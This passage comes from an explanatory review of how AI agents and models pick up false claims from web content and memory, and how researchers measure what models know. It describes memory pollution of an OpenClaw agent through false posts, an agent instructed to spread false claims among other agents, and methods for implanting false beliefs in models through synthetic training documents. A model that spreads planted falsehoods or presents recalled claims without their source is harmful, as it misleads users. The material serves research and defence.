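Checking a note when it is written cannot catch information that becomes outdated later. Lam and colleagues therefore adopt a formula that lowers a note's weight over time, *w* = exp(−(*t*/η)^κ). Here *t* is the time since the system last successfully retrieved the note, η sets how quickly the weight falls, and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, a note last retrieved 30 days ago has a weight of 0.37.

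Time since last use is a poor sign of whether a note is still true. A note about a bridge closure may be out of date next week, while a note of the year the bridge opened will stay correct. Because each successful retrieval resets this time, an outdated note that an agent uses daily would keep a high weight, while a correct note that it rarely needs would lose weight over time.

### False web content that outlasts the session

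Most of these experiments used puzzles, simulated tasks or conversations, not scraped web pages. They show that agents can damage good information, but not how often an agent that reads the web for months ends up with false notes. To measure that, researchers would need to check notes based on real pages against both the pages and the facts. Two experiments with simulated web content come closer to such a test.

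OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, can check email, news and other sources in the background while its user is away. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when OpenClaw reads false posts this way. They built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and added posts that recommended unsafe software versions or flawed financial products, or cited nonexistent academic papers. The posts contained no hidden instructions.

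The researchers then asked the agent to save what it had learned. Their requests ranged from a casual hint to an explicit instruction to review the whole session, and none mentioned the false posts. Finally, they started a new session and gave the agent a task related to one of the posts.

| Request to save | False content saved | Later answer misled | Later answer misled, with web search available |
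|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 22.2% |
| Explicit instruction to review the session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 42.2% |

The effect was weaker in a more realistic test where only one of the first 20 posts was false. With the strongest request, the agent saved the false content 28.9% of the time, and the content misled it in 17.8% of its later answers. Web search reduced the second figure to 11.1%.

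These percentages apply to one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, and they appear to rest on only 45 runs each. The route into memory still matters because it hides the source. An agent that finds a false page while answering a question may link to it, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that the agent can later recall the same claim from memory and present it as its own knowledge. The user may never have seen the original post.

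The other experiment shows how a false claim can survive after its author stops promoting it. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put one agent instructed to promote false claims in a group with five that had no such instruction. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories, and could search a small simulated web. Any agent that accepted a claim published an article supporting it, which the others could find.

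When asked directly about the 540 invented claims, the models accepted at most 9.1% of them. After ten rounds of interaction, the average acceptance rate ranged from 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 94.5% for Qwen3-32B, with GPT-5.5 at 50.4%. In a separate test with two small models, the agent promoting the claims left after round 5, and acceptance at round 10 was within 0.8 percentage points of its earlier level, whether the claims were plausible or absurd.

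Memory may not have been the main reason, because the false articles also stayed online and agents that believed them could publish more.

Yu and colleagues then tested two kinds of correction after the promoting agent had left. Without any correction, acceptance of the claim was 84.4%. Adding refuting articles to the simulated web lowered it to 57.1%, and sending a correction directly to every agent lowered it to 27.8%.

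## Methods for checking what a system has learned

In most of the laboratory experiments, researchers knew which claims were false because they had invented them. Nobody has a list of the false claims in the billions of real pages that a model has read. Researchers have six main ways to find out what such a model has learned and how much of it is true. Suppose they apply each one to a model that gives 1913, the tourist office's mistaken date, as the year Harrowmere Bridge opened.

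### Questions with known answers

The simplest method is to ask a model questions without letting it search, then compare its answers with an answer key. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, which a program wrote from authoritative sources and then filtered to remove easy or ambiguous ones. One question is about the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident.

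If a model gives *c* correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect answers and declines *a* questions, its net score is 100(*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*). Its "hallucination rate" is *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including refusals. This rate includes wrong answers that the model copied faithfully from a web page.

When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, only three models had a net score (the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly) above zero, and the best scored 4.8. Gemini 4 Carbon leads version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy, with a net score of 54. Its hallucination rate of 11% implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net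 score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly. Leaving out partial answers, about 93% of Gemini's answers were therefore correct, compared with about 76% of Claude's. The questions are deliberately hard, so these figures do not estimate error rates in everyday use.

Answer keys contain mistakes too. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a research organisation, found about 29% of the test's chemistry and biology answers to be incorrect or misleading. Experts had spent only a few minutes on each question. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt OpenAI's SimpleQA as a set of 1,000 questions because the original contained wrong answers, duplicates and too many questions on some topics.

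Question sets mostly leave out rare facts, partly by design. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a set based on questions that interest many users, with answers that Wikipedia must support. The Wikipedia rule makes it likely that a model saw each fact in training, which is useful for measuring recall. But together the rules would exclude facts about a bridge that few people ask about and Wikipedia does not cover. According to the proof by Kalai and colleagues, pretrained models should be wrong most often about facts that appear only once in the training text. A model can therefore score high on popular facts and still get many rare ones wrong.

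One wrong answer does not show whether a model never stored a fact or stored it but failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates storage from recall by varying how much of the source text the model receives. For example, a tester could give the model a tourist office's page about a bridge, cut off just before the date "1913", and then separately ask a plain question about the date. If the model completes the page correctly but cannot answer the question, it has probably stored the date but cannot recall it reliably.

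Question sets test the two links together, so an answer of 1913 does not show which one broke.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FActScore (2023) was the first method to check long texts by splitting them into very small claims. From the sentence "Harrowmere Bridge opened in 1913 and replaced a ferry", a checker would take two claims and look for evidence on each. FActScore compared each claim with Wikipedia and marked it as supported or not. SAFE (2024) extended the search to Google.

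Many newer checkers use three verdicts, so that a claim with no evidence does not count as contradicted. They also try to limit searches, which are slow and expensive. *EAVer* (2026) has a model rate its confidence in each claim, group the claims by subject, and search only if a group contains a claim with medium or low confidence. However, a checker that had learned the 1913 date and was confident in it would approve it without searching.

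A checking model can be least reliable on the verdict that matters most, "contradicted". When Saeed and Razniewski had a person review their model's verdicts, the person agreed with between 88% and 94% of the "supported" and "insufficient evidence" verdicts. But the model used "contradicted" too often, as the comparison with Grokipedia showed. At least nine of its 33 "contradicted" verdicts on Wikipedia evidence were wrong.

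Claim-by-claim checks have found many errors even in answers that use web search. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each followed by two more questions. Claude Opus 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and 30% with it. On the research questions, search reduced the rate of reference errors, such as citing a source that does not exist, from 38.6% to 7%, and the rate of claims that the cited source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%.

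These methods compare a claim with pages, so they mainly test whether the system agrees with those pages, which may not be the ones the model learned from. In the bridge example, a checker that searches the web will probably find the tourist office's page and mark 1913 as supported.

### Drawing out a model's knowledge wholesale

Researchers can take subjects from the model's own answers instead of writing questions. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes GPTKB, the first large project of this kind. A program first prompted a model for facts about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer, as triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. The program then prompted the model for facts about every person, place or thing that appeared among the objects, and repeated the process with the new answers. The first run drew 101 million triples from GPT-4o-mini in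 27 hours and cost $3,500.

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1 for $14,000. Both runs identified subjects by name alone, so they could not distinguish the city of Munich from the film *Munich*. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a third version, which took its facts from GPT-5.1. Each subject was given a short description, and a model decided whether each new name referred to something already in the collection. This version took 47.7 million model calls, 70 days and $6,992, and produced 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million subjects.

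Researchers measure precision by checking a random sample. The table combines the audit of GPTKB version 1.5 in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) with the results for version 2.0 in *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026).

| Version and checker | True | Uncertain | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, checked by a model | 75% | 5.5% | 19.5% |
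| 2.0, checked by people | 94.5% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 2.0, checked by a model | 92.8% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| 2.0, checked by a model without the descriptions | 80.0% | 12.3% | 7.7% |

Without the descriptions, version 2.0's measured precision is only five points higher than version 1.5's, as the bottom row shows. This suggests that much of the apparent improvement comes from knowing which Munich a triple refers to, although the newer model may well know more. The checkers also differed. For version 1.5, an older open model judged each triple from five search snippets.

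Ghosh and colleagues also manually examined 50 triples that they could not verify as correct. In 32 of them the object was wrong, but often closely related to the right answer. One triple listed William McKinley as the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, when he had represented the 17th.

Saeed and Razniewski applied the same idea to whole encyclopedia articles. In a random sample of 1,000 articles that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory, Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. It supported 68.4% of the claims about those subjects, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle the other 30.5%. Support fell from 94.0% for subjects one step from the starting point to 56.0% for those six steps away, while the share of contradicted claims stayed at 2% or below.

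In a later paper on the same project, Saeed and Razniewski conclude that a model's dominant failure is "silence, not error". The data do not settle this, because the evidence neither confirms nor refutes some of the claims in the articles. The share of true claims could be anywhere from 68%, if all the unsettled claims are false, to about 99%, if they are all true. The tourist office's date would probably be one of these unsettled claims if Wikipedia had a short article on the bridge that did not give its opening date.

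Extracting triples also misses much of what a model knows. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) notes that a different prompt might extract more, so the result is a lower limit on the model's knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 100 marriages that it had recorded for only one spouse. For example, if it had named a woman as a man's wife, they asked it who her husband was. It gave the expected name 9% of the time, no answer 13% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 78%.

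Like a question set, this method tests both links together, but it can also cover subjects that nobody thought to ask about. If the model produced a triple with the 1913 date, it would be among 38 million others, and a random check of 200 would have about a 1 in 190,000 chance of including it.

### Agreement among repeated answers

A model's uncertainty can warn of an error even when nobody knows the right answer. *HalluScan* (2026) describes one way to measure it, called semantic entropy. A program asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "1913" and "It opened in 1913" count as the same answer. If a share *p*ₖ of the answers falls into group *k*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ. The entropy is zero when all the answers agree. If a model answers 1931 five times, 1913 three times and 1927 twice, the entropy is about 1.03, which suggests that the model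 is unsure.

Asking a model the same question ten times takes roughly ten times as much computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal activity, using a simple classifier called a probe. On Llama-2-7B, these probes detected hallucinations better than probes trained directly to predict accuracy, but not as well as methods that use ten times as much computation.

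Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that a wrong answer can have an entropy of zero and therefore pass as reliable, and proposes another measure of uncertainty for such cases. But a model that has firmly learned a false date may not be uncertain by any measure. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) suggests that consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced later in training, but it does not test these explanations.

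Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong and it would repeat 40 of those errors every time. Removing the 60 inconsistent errors and no correct answers would still leave 40 errors among 940 answers, or 4.3%.

The model may answer 1913 all ten times if the tourist office's page was the only one in the training text that dated the bridge, but its answers are more likely to vary if other pages gave 1931. Checking for agreement therefore tests neither link directly, and it gives the best warning when web pages give different answers. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a set of 544 easy prompts that tests whether models get the answer right every time. The set has an answer key, so a consistent mistake would count as a failure.

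### How deeply a model holds a claim

A model can repeat a claim when asked about it directly but ignore it in other tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model can hold a false fact. They implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F.

Their most successful technique was to train the model on 40,000 documents that another model had written as though the fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this with stating the fact in the model's instructions and with directly editing the weights associated with it. They then ran three kinds of test:

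- **Generalisation.** They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the false temperature.
- **Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text, and had another model argue with it for four turns.
- **Internal representations.** They trained a probe on statements known to be true or false, then used it to classify statements of the implanted fact.

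Facts given in the instructions affected the model's work, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. Editing the model's weights rarely changed its behaviour on related tasks. Facts from the synthetic documents usually passed all three kinds of test unless they contradicted basic knowledge. For example, a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to the implanted facts.

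A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted false facts from true ones, detected most of the implanted facts. It missed all the false events dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five plausible false events from before it. Ordinary mistakes may also be hard to detect, because a wrong date for a minor bridge is plausible too. Even where the probe succeeded, it may have detected a quirk of the synthetic documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. But 40,000 documents is far more than the web is likely to contain about Harrowmere Bridge, so the bridge's date may be less firmly embedded in a model than these implanted facts.

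Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept whatever fact appears in a special part of its prompt. They counted a response only if it acted on the fact without mentioning where the fact came from. On simple questions about false facts that the model had not trained on, such responses made up 9% of the total for the original Qwen3-8B, 65% after training on documents about 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When challenged, the model gave up these facts more readily than models trained on one fact each, but it could still distinguish real people and places from invented ones, an ability that the single-fact models largely lost.

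Sutradhar and Roger also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's internal activity. The original model showed clear signs of treating the supplied facts as false, but the trained model did not. A further round of training penalised the model for mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes its behavioural scores harder to trust, because the training optimised the same quantity that the tests measure.

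To test the bridge's date in this way, a researcher could ask whether soldiers leaving for the First World War might have crossed the bridge, then challenge the answer. A model that consistently reasons from 1913 has firmly absorbed that date. It would reason the same way from a true date, so these tests can't show whether the page was right.

### Tracing an answer to training text

The most direct way to test the link between a system and a web page is to search for the system's answer in the text the model trained on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for open models, searching trillions of tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the tool splits the answer into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest passage that appears word for word in the training text. The tool discards matches that break a word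 or lie inside a longer match.

In one example, a model's biography of Céline Dion matches the training text in several places. One match ends with "she won the 1988" and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest", but neither contains the whole claim that she won the contest in 1988. A match proves that the words were in the training text, but not that they were about the same subject, caused the answer or were true.

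Finding no match proves little either, because a model may have learned the claim from different wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested exact matching on code with renamed variables. It worked well on snippets of seven tokens, but above 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method's. The renaming left only short stretches of matching code, which many documents shared.

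Matches can also be rare in the part of an answer that matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced a model's answers to moral questions and found that 86% of the matched tokens were in its reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. This is partly because a decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning behind it.

For Harrowmere Bridge, the tool might find the tourist office's sentence, a copy on a travel site and a local history page that gives the year as 1931. An investigator could then check each page's accuracy against better evidence. To prove that the tourist office's page caused the answer, researchers would have to train another model without that page. Outsiders can't run the search or the retraining for most commercial models.

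### The circularity argument

Most of these methods rely on web text at some point. A general objection is that a checker that uses the same web text as the system will inherit the web's errors and accept them as correct. This argument depends on four premises, some stronger than others.

Most automated checkers, and many human ones, get their evidence from the web. The finding that 94.5% of the triples in GPTKB 2.0 were true came from comparing them with web evidence. Some checkers do not search at all. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) studies models that judge claims from their own knowledge. The labels it treats as correct for some test claims came from FActScore, an automated checker that relies on Wikipedia. Errors in Wikipedia could therefore affect both the model and the labels used to grade it.

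The evidence used to check a system often shares its origin, to varying degrees, with the evidence the system learned from. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) does not treat models from six companies as independent because they share training data and methods. A second model's agreement is therefore weak evidence. Saeed and Razniewski reduced the problem by searching only for an article's subject, so the article's claims could not influence which evidence they found. In one set of checks, they also blocked Wikipedia and its copies and used 133 selected websites instead. But two reputable websites can still share a source, for example by taking a date from the same tourist office.

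A checker that reads the same web pages as the system can catch claims that misstate those pages, but it can't catch errors in the pages themselves. For most claims, the pages are probably right and this limit doesn't matter. Suppose 5% of a system's claims are false, 3% because the pages are wrong and 2% because the system misread them. A checker that reads the same pages perfectly would catch only the 2% and report a precision of 98%, when the true figure is 95%.

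The assumption that a checker has no other information to correct an error with is most likely to hold for rare subjects, where there may be no other page that contradicts the false one.

Web-based checks are therefore still useful despite their circularity, but they measure agreement with the web, so they will usually overstate precision. The overstatement is likely to be greatest where few independent pages exist.

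### Evidence from outside the shared web

The main reply to the circularity argument is that checkers can use evidence with a different origin. This evidence takes more effort to obtain, and each kind suits only some claims.

Independent records, such as a council's construction file, are the natural choice for checking historical facts. But many exist only on paper, and finding the right one can take hours.

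For checking statistics, primary data are better than a page that repeats the figure. A checker can recalculate a total from the original data, as Full Fact's fact checkers could do with the number of small-boat arrivals. This takes some skill, and the original data can contain errors or use an unexpected definition.

Some claims can be checked with a new measurement. A surveyor can measure the length of Harrowmere Bridge without reading anything about it, though this requires a visit and suitable equipment. Measurement usually cannot establish the date of a past event. For example, examining the steel would not reveal the day the bridge opened.

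Testers can check a model's predictions against later outcomes. If a model states that a bridge will reopen in March, a tester can record the statement and wait to see whether it does. The model cannot have copied the outcome from a web page, because the outcome was not yet known when the model answered. However, the developer may replace the model before the result arrives, and the method does not work for claims about past events.

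Human experts can weigh conflicting evidence and may notice that a source is unreliable, but they are expensive. When they have only a few minutes per question, they can let errors through, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. They may also rely on the web. An expert who visits an archive adds new evidence, but one who searches for the bridge online may find only the tourist office's page.

Checking claims costs far more than producing them. GPTKB 2.0 cost about $0.0002 per triple to produce. If a person earning $30 an hour needed five minutes to check each triple, each check would cost $2.50, and the whole collection about $96 million. If each triple required archive research costing $100, the total would be about $3.8 billion.

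Researchers can avoid most of this cost by checking a random sample against outside evidence. If 95% of 400 sampled claims prove true, the share of true claims in the whole collection is probably within about two points of that figure, however large the collection is. At $100 per claim, the sample would cost $40,000. Researchers could also check more of the claims about rare subjects, where web-based checks are weakest, and weight the results to match the collection's mix of subjects. The sample would provide an estimate of how many dates are wrong, but it would almost certainly leave out Harrowmere Bridge and so would not correct that date.
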